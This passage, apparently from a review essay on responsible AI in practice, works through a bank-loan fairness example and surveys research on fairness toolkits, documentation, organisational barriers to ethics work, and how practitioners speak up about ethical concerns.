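| Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 30% | 10% |
| Share of all decisions that were right | 80% | 90% |

The true positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom the model approves. It is 90 out of 120 in group A and 45 out of 60 in group B, or 75% in both. The model satisfies a fairness metric called equal opportunity, which requires these rates to match. But it approves 50% of group A and 25% of group B, a ratio of 0.5. It therefore fails the four-fifths test, a rule of thumb from American employment law under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

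Even a model that predicted repayment perfectly would not resolve the conflict, because it would approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B, leaving the ratio at 0.5. To pass the test without refusing more people in group A, the bank would have to approve 80 people in group B, of whom at most 60 would repay. If it also kept group B's true positive rate at 75%, all 30 extra loans would go to people who wouldn't repay.

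The bank has to decide which failure matters more. It should look at the true positive rate if it is worried about turning away good borrowers, and at approval rates if it is worried that group B has too little access to credit, whatever the reason.

A team that calculates every metric first can avoid this decision and report a metric that makes the model look good. It could announce that 90% of approved applicants repay in both groups, or that the model is more accurate for group B. AI Fairness 360 alone offered more than 70 metrics in 2022, so a team could usually find a flattering one. The practitioners whom Mothilal and colleagues interviewed described selecting among methods for reducing bias, not among metrics, but the temptation to pick a flattering result is similar. In a test of this size, a gap of seven percentage points between the true positive rates could easily appear by chance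 when the real gap is zero. If a team tries ten methods and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that gap may be small only by chance.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real disparities between them, even if the data represent the population well. In the loan example, the model is right more often for group B partly because fewer people in that group would repay, so a refusal is more likely to be correct.

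The paper also shows that comparisons between groups may be invalid when the data selectively exclude people, unless the team states its assumptions about how they were left out. A real bank has this problem because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can calculate approval rates but has to estimate true positive rates.

### Deleting the sensitive attribute

Many practitioners respond by removing sensitive attributes, such as sex or ethnicity, from the data. In the toolkit study by Deng and colleagues, nine of the 11 participants assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven tried to make their model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes, but none of the seven considered whether other variables could act as proxies by carrying much of the same information.

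The loan example shows how deleting the group column can go wrong. Suppose the bank deletes it and, to keep the arithmetic simple, knows only where each applicant lives. In group A, 160 of the 200 applicants live in the north of the city, while 160 of the 200 in group B live in the south. Where people live makes no difference to repayment within either group, so 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay in both districts. In the north, 96 people from group A and 12 from group B would repay, or 54% of all applicants there, compared with 36% in the south.

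If the model approves anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, it approves everybody in the north and nobody in the south, which means 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The approval ratio drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and the true positive rates, which used to match, are now 80% and 20%. Forty-eight good borrowers in group B are denied loans because of where they live. If the bank has deleted the group column from its test data as well, it can't see the problem.

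The law may require a bank to keep such an attribute out of its lending model. The model can still be unfair without it, and the bank still needs the attribute for testing.

### What toolkits change

Toolkits meant to prevent such mistakes can also make it easier to skip thinking through the choices involved. Most participants in the toolkit study copied code directly from the examples, and only one tried to reason through what the choice of metric or sensitive attribute would mean. They had about 30 minutes to explore two unfamiliar toolkits, so some haste was natural. Still, several said they would work the same way in their jobs, and in a separate survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest available solution.

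In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues tried to separate the effect of fairness toolkits from that of the people who use them. They recruited 30 practitioners between April and June 2022. Those who already knew a toolkit did one modelling task. The others did one task, followed a toolkit tutorial and then did a second task, so the researchers could compare each person before and after the tutorial.

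The toolkits made participants more aware of fairness metrics and more likely to use them. They did not affect whether participants thought about harms outside the metrics or asked whether to build the system at all. The toolkits could encourage people to treat fairness as a checklist item. Training, personal background and the employer's incentives also affected how people used the toolkits.

Even a before-and-after comparison doesn't show what effect the toolkits had, because anyone who has just finished a fairness tutorial will expect the next task to be about fairness. The researchers also recruited partly through the toolkits' online communities, whose members probably care more about fairness than most. Toolkits have since spread, but in their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues still found too few that suited particular applications and ways of working.

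### Explaining what a model does

When a result looks suspicious, a team may turn to an interpretability tool, which is meant to show how a model reaches its predictions. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using two such tools and surveyed another 197 to learn whether the tools helped them find common problems in a model. One tool built models that add up a separate effect for each variable, so a person can inspect each effect on a graph. The other, SHAP, works on existing models. It takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the variables. According to Jude's (2020) summary of the paper, data scientists tended to trust both tools too much.

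In the loan example, SHAP would give a correct but incomplete explanation. The model predicts a 36% chance of repayment for an applicant from the south, against an average of 45%, and SHAP would attribute the nine-point difference to the address. Group B would not appear in the SHAP graph, because the model has no variable for group membership. A data scientist who saw only that graph could conclude that group membership played no role.

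The explanation also depends on the people used for comparison. If the sample contained only northern applicants, the average would be 54% and the same address would appear to subtract 18 points. One interviewee told Mothilal and colleagues that the team sometimes had to break SHAP's assumptions, for instance by running it on only 40 or 50 data points, to satisfy the employer's commitment to transparency. The interviewee knew to treat the results with caution, but a customer who sees the finished graph may not.

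Colleagues inside the company don't always listen to warnings either. A senior data scientist tried to tell nontechnical colleagues that an assumption about the data might affect some predictions. They weren't interested as long as the model performed well and the graphs looked good.

### Writing it down

Documentation should let the next person see such assumptions. A common format is the model card, a short description of a model's design, purpose, risks and limits. Seven of the 22 practitioners in the study by Mothilal and colleagues said the model cards they wrote or read at work weren't very informative, because the cards left out how the team had made its choices. A card for the loan model might list "may disadvantage some groups" as a risk but leave out that the team had deleted the group column and kept the address.

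Small decisions can greatly affect people outside the team. One project used satellite images to work out which places most needed roads. Four or five people drew the boundaries of each area by hand, and anyone living just outside a line could miss out on a road. The data scientist who described the project thought that recording these decisions would have made the team more accountable. But often nobody is available to read such a record. Seventeen of the 22 interviewees said their bosses were not available to hear about technical choices that could affect fairness.

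Mothilal and colleagues suggest that teams link each flaw in the data to the repair they made, the assumptions behind it, the result and the value it was meant to serve. For the loan model, a team might write that the bank lacked repayment records for refused applicants, estimated them from similar people it had approved, and assumed that the two groups behaved alike. A reader could then challenge the assumption. The researchers drew the format from their interviews and from political philosophy, and they have not shown that teams would keep using it under a deadline.

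Teams can also lose their own work when records are missing. Sambasivan and colleagues report from their interviews that an American robotics team lost four months of medical data after collaborators changed the format without understanding what it was for. Another American team, which had a rare chance to collect data in a Nordic ocean, wrote a plan in advance and took detailed notes. When a problem turned up later, the team saved a large part of the dataset because it had noted when it stopped for lunch.

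## Why does ethics work lose out to other goals?

Practitioners often know what a careful team would do about an ethical issue but lack the time, money or authority to do it. Ali and colleagues looked for the reasons at technology and consulting firms with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Most of their 25 interviewees were current or former ethics workers, but four worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. The researchers included these four to get the view of the people ethics workers deal with. They also spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics.

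### Goodwill without authority

The ethics workers found most product teams "agreeable". Kate, a doctoral student who had held ethics roles at several companies, said everyone was happy to help. (All names are pseudonyms.) The ethics workers had more trouble with senior management. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said sometimes no vice president would speak up for the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch, because senior leaders had no incentive to. So an ethics worker could recommend a change but couldn't order it, and often had no budget for work such as relabelling a dataset.

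Ali and colleagues see this as decoupling. For example, a company might publish a fairness policy that its teams ignore, or every team might run a fairness test while nobody checks whether the products become fairer. They draw on the organisational researchers Bromley and Powell, who argued in 2012 that companies tend to carry out their policies because public demands for openness make ignoring them look like a moral failing, but that the policies often have little effect. Bromley and Powell expected such ineffective policies mainly where results are hard to measure and where insiders champion a cause that came from outside. AI ethics fits both conditions well. But the interviewees also described more direct resistance, in which members of a product team acknowledged a criticism and then said they wouldn't act on it.

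Siva, a director at a large technology company, had never consulted its fairness team. He said that small teams couldn't audit every product and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He believed that ethical issues rarely came up because the company was well managed. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. One director doesn't represent all directors, but managers may well believe there are no problems if nobody has the job of reporting them.

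Ethics workers may also be less visible than they think. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

### Launch dates come first

Product managers decide how a team spends its time, and senior managers set launch dates with investors in mind. Sam, who had moved from a large technology company to a non-profit, said nobody was hostile, but teams would answer, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

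Teams often made this worse by consulting the ethics workers only after they had trained the model, when any serious recommendation threatened the launch date. Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought most of the annoyance would disappear if the two sides talked early, and wondered why teams left it so late. One likely reason is that teams are reluctant to request an ethics review after an earlier one delayed a launch.

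Late consultation also came up in interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and executives for *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2024 or later). A legal adviser described pilot projects that worked technically but stalled over hard questions about misuse that nobody had asked at the start.

Kate got around some of the resistance by rarely using the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and telling them she was there to help them make a better product. This works when the fairer product is also the better one, as with a speech recogniser that understands more of its users. It works less well when the right advice is to leave AI out of a feature, a situation several interviewees had faced.

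### Nobody can measure a harm that didn't happen

Many technology companies use a "North Star" metric, a single number, such as monthly users, that every team tries to raise and that promotions depend on. Dave, who worked on user safety, once heard that if the chief executive had tied such a metric to ethics, it "would have just changed everything".

James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that made money by keeping people engaged. His team looked at ways to make the company's AI products more responsible by slowing users down a little. To persuade the company, the team had to prove that doing nothing would lose it more money than making the change. James never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to producing it. Without that evidence, the company kept favouring engagement.

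When ethics workers offered fairness toolkits, engineers asked what score counted as a pass, such as 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer, so ethics workers spent time inventing ways to measure ethics when they could have been working on the products.

Responsible AI practitioners already faced a demand for numbers in late 2019, when Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 of them from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. Of the 26, 21 were based in the United States. Most said the lack of suitable metrics was one of their biggest challenges. They had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left, even where none of these applied. Some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones.

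### Reorganisations and personal risk

Technology companies often rearrange their teams, partly because they develop software in short cycles and like to change direction quickly. James had three bosses in three months. He couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried, so he risked repeating it.

Reorganisations are especially hard on ethics workers without formal authority, because they depend on personal relationships more than most. Dave used to find out who had influence on a team and make sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, described having to contact engineers, but not too often. When the company moves those engineers elsewhere, the ethics worker has to build new relationships, whereas a rule requiring every team to test its model would still apply.

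The lack of such rules also puts individuals at risk. If no procedure can stop a harmful launch, somebody has to object, and doing so may hold up a colleague's promotion. Sam called it "a risky thing to do". Dave started the ethics programme at one company but left because he expected to be the one who discovered a problem just before or after a launch, with no protection if he reported it. He also thought the people who had to report such problems were often too junior for the decision.

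Speaking up seems to be riskiest for people from marginalised backgrounds. Ayesha, a Black woman, said that the people most committed to the work were often those who had experienced discrimination themselves. She felt she had to speak up when she thought something terrible was happening. Some of the responses reminded her of racist and misogynistic internet forums, yet she felt obliged to answer politely. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020. Ali and colleagues don't compare how often different groups suffered for speaking up, so their evidence rests on what interviewees felt and observed. Still, it makes sense that relying on volunteers to object will be hardest on those who feel they can't keep quiet.

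### What practitioners had in 2019, and what they wanted

Of the 26 practitioners whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance reviews. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model headed for release. A few people described stress, and some had left their organisations by October 2020, although the researchers don't establish why.

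The researchers sorted what they heard into common practices, less common ones that seemed to be emerging, and practices that interviewees hoped for.

| Question | Common | Emerging | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the organisation act? | After bad press or pressure from regulators | Before release, through reviews that involve several teams | Early enough to anticipate risks |
| How does it measure success? | Revenue, clicks and similar figures | Organisation-wide measures of ethical risk | Measures that include the effect on society |
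| Who is accountable? | Often nobody, because roles are unclear | Several teams, with review boards and a route to management | Everyone who works on a product, with a review before each release |
| How does it settle conflicts? | Individuals rely on their own values and contacts | Formal incentives, often too rigid to reward ethics work | Leaders apply the organisation's stated values |

Not all of the emerging practices were improvements. In the last row, the organisation has taken over decisions that individuals used to improvise, but its incentives still favour other goals. Some of these incentives rewarded complicated technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them. An employee with good contacts might have done better when individuals made these decisions themselves.

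"Common" here means common among the 26 people the researchers found through convenience and snowball sampling, so the table can't show what share of companies worked in each way. It mainly shows how much depended on individuals. For example, one participant took screenshots of bad algorithmic results and circulated them to build support.

### Conflicts over whose values count

Colleagues who all want a responsible product may still want different things from it. For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners at 10 organisations between April and June 2022. Nearly all of the practitioners worked for American employers. A recruitment agency found people who already dealt with responsible AI in their jobs.

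In some organisations, individual employees started the ethics work. One program manager called them "responsible innovation vigilantes". They could choose the values that mattered for their own product, but they had to persuade and teach their colleagues on top of their normal work. A product manager at an energy company took it on because new rules seemed to be coming and "somebody had to do it". Two practitioners said that people gave up these duties because they couldn't combine them with their own jobs.

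In other companies, senior managers chose the values. Practitioners then got time and support, but only to work on those values. One engineer imagined that the discussions about values had "happened above my pay grade", since the list was already final when the project arrived. Some companies had a central team to advise on responsible AI, but product teams didn't always know whom to contact. A manager of one such programme described it as a "hodgepodge", a word that appears in the paper's title.

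Eighteen of the 23 practitioners were comfortable discussing privacy and security, which compliance departments supported. Teams with only a month or two dealt with these values before fairness or explainability. Teams can therefore keep postponing a value that has no department or measure to support it, without anyone deciding to drop it.

Colleagues also disagreed about basic questions. A senior data scientist at a non-profit said that about half the team believed one set of values could cover all its products, while the other half was "vehemently opposed". Varanasi and Goyal found that most of these conflicts arose while people were still working out what a value meant, and that teams often abandoned the discussion at that point.

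Clients could also overrule a team. A company building a system to manage street lighting wanted to prioritize areas with more crime so that they wouldn't go dark. The client replied that vandals there would only break the lights again and repairs would pile up. It cared more about efficiency, and the proposal was postponed. The client's worry was reasonable, but the people who walked through those areas at night had no say in the decision.

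Values can also conflict with each other. In the CSIRO interviews, for instance, fairness could conflict with privacy when a team collected more personal data to make a model fairer. If somebody notices the unfairness late, the team may have to rebuild the model, starting with the data. But one engineer saw an advantage in late objections, because they gave developers a chance to improve the product before it harmed anyone.

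The Spanish companies studied in *Operationalising AI ethics: how are companies bridging the gap between practice and principles?* (Ibáñez and Olmeda, 2022) seem to have had related difficulties. Ibáñez and Olmeda held 22 semi-structured interviews and two focus groups, mainly about principles, privacy, explainability and fairness. The interviewees also raised accountability and how companies oversee their systems. The researchers recommended training, a specific code of ethics and attention to an algorithm throughout its life. According to Khan and colleagues, interviewees had suggested some of these themselves. Their suggestions are indirect evidence of difficulties, since people rarely ask for training or a code if they already have one that works. Ibáñez and Olmeda also acknowledge that the number and type of companies limit their findings.

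### How common is the problem?

More than 120 of the 161 papers reviewed by Deng and colleagues mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. The examples range from the study by Holstein and colleagues to papers from 2025. With so many separate studies mentioning it, the problem can't be limited to the companies that Ali and colleagues reached.

The count is a less reliable guide to how serious the problem is, because a paper counts once whether one interviewee complained or all of them did. Researchers also tend to recruit people who do ethics work and ask what gets in their way. Ali and colleagues told participants in advance that they were interested in organisational barriers, so it's unsurprising that participants described some.

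Studies from 2024 and 2025 report that responsible AI has more dedicated jobs than before, but still far fewer staff than core AI development. Deng and colleagues found a particular shortage of designers, policy specialists and people who work with users. Engineers who could test for fairness spend their time building models instead. In two of the studies, from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said they had time only for superficial bias checks.

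Understaffing can also lead to more understaffing. Deng and colleagues link it to burnout, because the remaining staff take on work outside their roles. In some studies, practitioners said that many colleagues avoided responsible AI in favor of projects with better resources, which presumably left even fewer people to do the work.

### Startups

Startups have less bureaucracy, which may make it easier for an employee who notices a problem to fix it. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) found that individuals at smaller or less visible organisations generally had more power to make decisions, but that these organisations had less money and less developed methods for checking bias. The 17 interviewees included 12 people from startups, a city official, an investor and staff of two listed companies.

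Training the same model several times on the same data can produce versions with different faults, so a rich company can train many and release the best. One startup, which trained models on videos, mostly of dogs, could afford to train only one. Only the interviewee whose employer most resembled a large technology company described training several and choosing among them. Users of two language-learning startups expected translations as good as Google's, which the startups lacked the resources to match. Both startups reduced the scope of their products, which was probably the responsible choice but may have lost them users.

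Startups also postpone ethics because they don't yet have a finished product. In a 2020 study of startup-like environments, Vakkuri and colleagues heard the argument that a system was "just a prototype". *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites their interviews as a sign that some software companies disregard professional ethics. That judgment may be too harsh on a team that doesn't know whether its idea will work. The prototype argument is weaker for choices that are hard to reverse. If a prototype learns from data that leave out older people, and customers like it, the company will probably build the real product on the same data.

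The largest source on startups, *Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), reports a survey answered by 225 AI startups between January and March 2021. Almost half had fewer than 11 employees. About 58% of the startups, or roughly 130, had ethical AI principles, but many of these had never made a sacrifice to follow them, such as dropping training data, firing someone or turning down a sale. *Start ups and AI ethics*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, puts the share that had made no such sacrifice at 40%, but it is unclear whether this means 40% of all the firms or of those with principles. The number that had made one would be about 40 in the first case and about 80 in the second.

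A firm that has never given anything up for its principles may still take them seriously, because it may never have faced a hard choice. But only 6% of the startups contacted replied, and those with principles were probably keener to answer. The researchers adjusted for visible differences between firms that did and didn't reply, but couldn't adjust for how much the founders cared about ethics.

Startups that shared data with large technology firms, or that had experience with the European Union's data protection law, were more likely to have taken costly steps. Bessen and colleagues suggest that large partners may pass on their standards. Large firms may instead choose partners that are already careful, and a survey taken at a single time can't distinguish between the two explanations. The published version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), also reports that startups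 with ethics policies were more likely to seek expert advice and more diverse training data.

### The managers' side

Researchers have interviewed few senior managers, so most evidence about their reasons comes from people whose requests they turned down. The startup survey is an exception because it went to founders and executives. Impink (2024), in *AI Startups and Ethics*, notes that dropping data or refusing business is expensive and that startups "do not have slack resources". Young firms often need to get their product to market quickly to survive.

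Larger companies can afford a delay, but they can't be sure it will be worth it. In an invented example, a product will earn $200,000 a month, and a fairness test just before launch would delay it by a month. The product has a 5% chance of a serious fault that would cost the company $2 million, and the test would let the team find and fix it in that month. On average, the test saves $100,000 and costs $200,000 in lost earnings, so a manager who considers only the company's money will skip it.

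The test is even less attractive from the manager's own position, because in 19 cases out of 20 it finds nothing and the manager has missed the launch date with no proof of having prevented anything. Nobody actually knows that the chance is 5%, and James's team was supposed to supply that kind of evidence.

If the fault would also cost customers $3 million that the company would never have to repay, the test saves $250,000 on average once their losses are counted. A manager who considers only the company's finances would therefore skip a test that is worthwhile overall. If the team plans the test from the beginning, it may delay the launch by only a week, at a cost of about $50,000. The test then pays off even for the company, which is a good argument for involving ethics workers early.

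Some product teams also feared that making a model fairer would make it less accurate or reduce revenue. Dave often heard this concern but said that it didn't happen in practice, though his experience may not apply to every product.

Managers can have legal reasons both for and against ethics work. Sienna, a social scientist who had worked at two large technology companies, said that neither the law nor the research was clear, which made it hard to argue that a company had to take a particular step. Testing can also bring legal risks, since it may require sensitive data about users. Deng and colleagues also report that leaders are often reluctant to show unfinished features to outsiders without clear rules for managing the risk. But where the law is clear, the fear of breaking it helps ethics workers. Practitioners in the 2019 interviews used legal and reputational risk to win support, asking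 in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out.

### Is it ethics washing?

Critics' less charitable explanation is ethics washing, in which companies invent or exaggerate a concern for ethics to look good. In *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an interviewee at an AI startup accused Google of using its ethics groups to look like "a nice company out of a garage in Palo Alto". This is the opinion of someone outside Google who may work for a competitor.

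MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that, according to some insiders, some organisations had a responsible AI framework only for the sake of their reputation. An adviser said companies base their principles on what they already do, so the principles require little change. In most of the article's examples, though, the obstacles were unclear responsibility, rewards for speed and a lack of staff, and it concluded overall that commitment was not the main thing missing.

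The goodwill that ethics workers met in product teams also counts against the idea that the whole effort is a pretence, but less than it seems to. Ethics workers spent more time with teams that cared and sometimes stopped dealing with those that didn't, so they probably met more goodwill than was typical. Engineers' goodwill is also little evidence of why directors created an ethics team. Ayesha thought leaders must have supported the work to some extent, or her team wouldn't have existed, but leaders who mainly wanted good publicity would have created one too.

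Decoupling can explain why recommendations fail without assuming that anyone is lying. Leaders may sincerely approve a policy and then keep paying people to launch products quickly. Their sincerity makes little difference to the person the product harms, but it affects how the problem can be fixed. A sincere company may respond to better evidence or an earlier review, while one that only wants publicity will need outside pressure. It is hard to distinguish the two through interviews with ethics workers. Budgets would be more informative, as would records of what happened when an ethics team asked for a delay.

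Companies can also use sincere ethics work as publicity. A research director in the study by Varanasi and Goyal was helping teams make their language models explainable, and worried that the company wanted explanations mainly to persuade people to buy the software. Two other practitioners had similar concerns about privacy and trust, fearing that customers would rely too heavily on a product that the company advertised as completely responsible.

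## Whom do practitioners hold responsible, and when do they speak up?

Like ethics workers, the people who build AI systems often say that somebody else makes the important decisions. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia to find out whom they held responsible for the ethics of AI systems. Seven worked mainly in universities, seven in the public sector and seven in private companies. Their projects included government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The interviewers deliberately left "ethics" undefined.

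### Passing responsibility along

Interviewees said that lawmakers, employers and clients decide what to build and within what limits, and that practitioners turn those instructions into software. After release, users do what they like with it, and the system may change as it learns from new data.

A public-sector practitioner said that an organisation first asks whether a use of data is legal, and described the question of whether it is ethical as "nice to think about" but too vague to come first. Others relied on their employer's values, including one who called their firm "a highly, highly ethical company" but couldn't remember what the letters in its motto stood for.

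Clients, who in Orr and Davis's definition include senior executives and research funders, made the final decisions about what to build. One interviewee described data scientists who were told only to maximise profit or clicks. A company that works this way may end up advertising on a neo-Nazi website because visitors there click a lot, even though nobody at the company wanted that.

Some interviewees also shifted responsibility to users and machines. One compared the work to making guns for an army: "you just did your job and you made the tool". Another imagined a medical system causing a death and said its developers would have to argue that their safety analysis was sound but that the system was too complicated to foresee everything.

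The practitioners also held themselves partly responsible, and Orr and Davis call them "constrained autonomous agents". One said there was always someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it". Clients rarely understood the methods well enough to discuss them, so practitioners made the technical decisions alone, sometimes in an afternoon.

In the earlier loan example, lawmakers forbid discrimination, the bank asks for a profitable model, a data scientist deletes the group column but keeps the address, and a loan officer follows the model's advice. When good borrowers in group B get no loan, everyone involved can blame someone else. But the data scientist was best placed to foresee the problem, and nobody had told them to keep the address.

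These interviews are good evidence of how practitioners talk about responsibility, but they don't establish who made each decision. Orr and Davis did not interview clients, lawmakers or users, who might have described the same projects differently. Responsibility can also spread across several companies when each builds one part of a system.

### How much authority developers think they have

Between February and October 2022, a researcher interviewed 40 AI developers in several countries about the ethics of their occupation. The questions included whether they could pause a project, or withdraw part of a product, while someone investigated a possible harm, and whether developers in their role should be able to.

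| Answer | Can do it | Ought to be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17 | 16 |
| Only by raising it with a manager | 13 | 18 |
| No | 7 | 1 |
| Not asked | 3 | 5 |

That is more authority than the Australian interviews suggest. But the figures measure what developers believed, and many of them may never have tried to stop anything. They also said that they had more authority before release than after it, and that senior staff had more than others.

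In the interviews, developers described themselves as well-meaning, but their employers hired them for technical skill and rewarded speed and profit. Seventeen considered the occupation neither ethical nor unethical, mostly because it was so new that nobody had asked which it was. Many called algorithms neutral tools, yet some of the same people described making ethical decisions that they saw as technical, such as which data to throw away or how much fairness to give up for more safety.

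In the previous five years, 27 of the 40 practitioners had been unsure of the ethical thing to do while working with a dataset or model. When asked where they had gone for help, or would go, 15 named colleagues and 11 named managers, while nine said there was nowhere to go. Nobody mentioned a code of ethics. Four described knowing the right thing to do but being unable to do it, and three of them left their team or company.

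### What happens when engineers object

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied people who had already noticed something wrong. Between May and August 2022, they asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They received 115 responses and interviewed 21 respondents. The engineers worked on all kinds of software, not only AI.

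Seventeen people wrote about military uses, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. These topics look quite different from the CSIRO table of principles, partly because these engineers weren't given a list. The researchers recruited people who wanted to discuss ethical concerns, so the counts don't measure how common each concern is among engineers generally.

The outcome depended heavily on how much of the employer's business a concern called into question.

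| Concern about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A fault in software that simulates construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data-entry error |
| A feature | Rounding map coordinates in a way that could deny people flood insurance | The client rejected a fix, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and he quit |
| A product | A model to find customers likely to take on debts they couldn't sustain | The consultant resigned and doubted that the project could continue |
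| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

The flood-insurance engineer had lost belongings in a flood himself. He proposed that the software answer "maybe" for properties near a boundary and that somebody check them, but the client said she didn't care.

Other engineers got further by leaving ethics out of the argument. One worried that a project to build a facial recognition system that identified people in pictures could lead to surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too understaffed for this and persuaded them to build something easier, which only checked whether two pictures showed the same person.

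Open refusal occasionally worked too. An engineer on hospital software refused to release a rushed update that might endanger patients, and told a manager to write him up or fire him. The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update. Some engineers refused more quietly, for example by deliberately doing a poor job on a tool for getting past spam filters. Resigning had mixed results. One client cancelled a project after a contractor left, but another company hired a replacement.

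Whether people felt able to take such risks often depended on their lives outside work. One engineer could act because he received life insurance money after his father's death. Another pointed out that Indian engineers on American H-1B visas, which tie a worker to an employer, may have to leave the country if they don't find a new job quickly. A friendly workplace didn't always help, because some people found it harder to confront a boss they liked.

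The job market also affects whether practitioners speak up. In 2022 one of these engineers argued that developers had a special duty to be difficult about ethics because they could always find another job within a week or two. But in IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), the founder of a tax software company said developers now feared they wouldn't find another job if they lost theirs.

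*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) describes a 2024 survey of 421 software developers in Silicon Valley. Over half regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer, IT Brew reports. Almost three-quarters said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a security feature that watches citizens. The question was hypothetical, and some may have said yes because they thought such a feature could be justified.

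### Who can criticise a project in a meeting

Most objections start as a remark in a meeting. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied the "license to critique", meaning how free people feel to raise an ethical concern, including one that no company guideline mentions. They borrowed the phrase from research on sustainability standards, which found that a list of approved concerns can make all others seem out of place.

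Companies rarely let outsiders watch such meetings, so the researchers had teams play *What Could Go Wrong?*, a card game. In each round, the players draw a card naming a technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Each player except the leader then adds a card with a type of user, an event or an unusual circumstance, such as "blind user", "random crashes" or "locusts". The group discusses what could go wrong in these combinations, and the leader picks a winner. Sixteen people took part, in three teams from two companies and one group of activists. Each group played for 90 minutes. In interviews afterwards, all but one participant compared the game with their usual discussions.

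People at work often dismissed a concern by calling it out of scope, which politely ended the discussion without anyone having to say the concern was wrong. One participant said that colleagues who heard about the climate impact of language models replied that they were using the models because they had been told to. Another described company meetings where so many people posted enthusiastic emojis about a new technology that it was hard to criticise it. A woman whom others had called "too negative" was saving her disagreements for the issues she cared about most.

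How openly participants spoke also depended on who was in the room. With peers, they talked about worker exploitation or surveillance of staff laptops, but some wouldn't have done so in front of managers. Yet one team played with its manager present, and its members said they didn't hold back. They were used to such conversations because their job was to give ethical guidance on products.

The game did get people talking. The "random crashes" card led one man to tell his teammates for the first time that a robot he had once worked on had killed its operator, although they had often discussed safety together. However, a participant who had run similar exercises said that people became defensive as soon as the discussion turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues conclude that games are unlikely to change products directly but may help people find colleagues who share their concerns.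 They didn't follow the teams afterwards, so nobody knows whether those colleagues later acted together.

### Which arguments count

People who feel free to speak up may still not be taken seriously. In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) drew on 75 interviews with engineers, researchers, open-source contributors and activists from early 2021 to late 2023. He found that colleagues tended to accept ethical arguments based on numbers or published research more readily than those based on personal experience.

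One engineer disliked model cards because two people might fill them in differently. His team was automating the cards, and he wondered whether a person needed to answer their questions at all. Automation would make the answers consistent, but it could hide a disagreement that the team ought to discuss.

A woman of colour working on virtual reality noticed that the device always gave her white virtual hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for a way to use the product with one hand. She cited research on how diversity brings users back before describing her own experience. She feared that colleagues would treat her view as a quirk of her identity. They told her that nobody had asked for these features, and the company made the hands grey.

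Numbers and research didn't help her either, so her case is weak evidence that colleagues reject only personal experience. The company may have responded only to paying customers. At another company, which made a body-scanning product, staff tried the scanner on themselves and talked openly about how it might affect people's body image. Their personal experience helped the team design something customers would want.

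The 75 interviews also overlap with the two studies above, so the three papers are not independent evidence. The same virtual-reality developer appears in the 2023 study, and the same remark about how men "take up space" in ethics discussions appears in the game study.

### Does a person's background affect whether they speak up?

Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software practitioners through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They recruited most participants in August 2024, then sought more women, people of colour and people from the Global South (here, mostly Africa) in January 2025.

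Among the 217 respondents, 123 said their employer's software had ethical issues, and most of the survey's questions about speaking up were only for them. Seventy-five of them, or 61%, felt that their employer valued their opinions on these issues. About a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene, and 19% rarely or never told senior colleagues what they thought.

Women were more likely than men to raise concerns with senior colleagues and to feel valued. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to feel valued and to say that their views had influenced the product. Olson and colleagues report test statistics but no standardised effect sizes for these differences. Dividing a test's Z value by the square root of the number of respondents gives a rough effect size. This is about 0.28 for the difference between women and men in raising concerns (Z = 3.08, 122 respondents)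 and about 0.33 for the difference between Black and white respondents in feeling valued. By a common rule of thumb, 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large.

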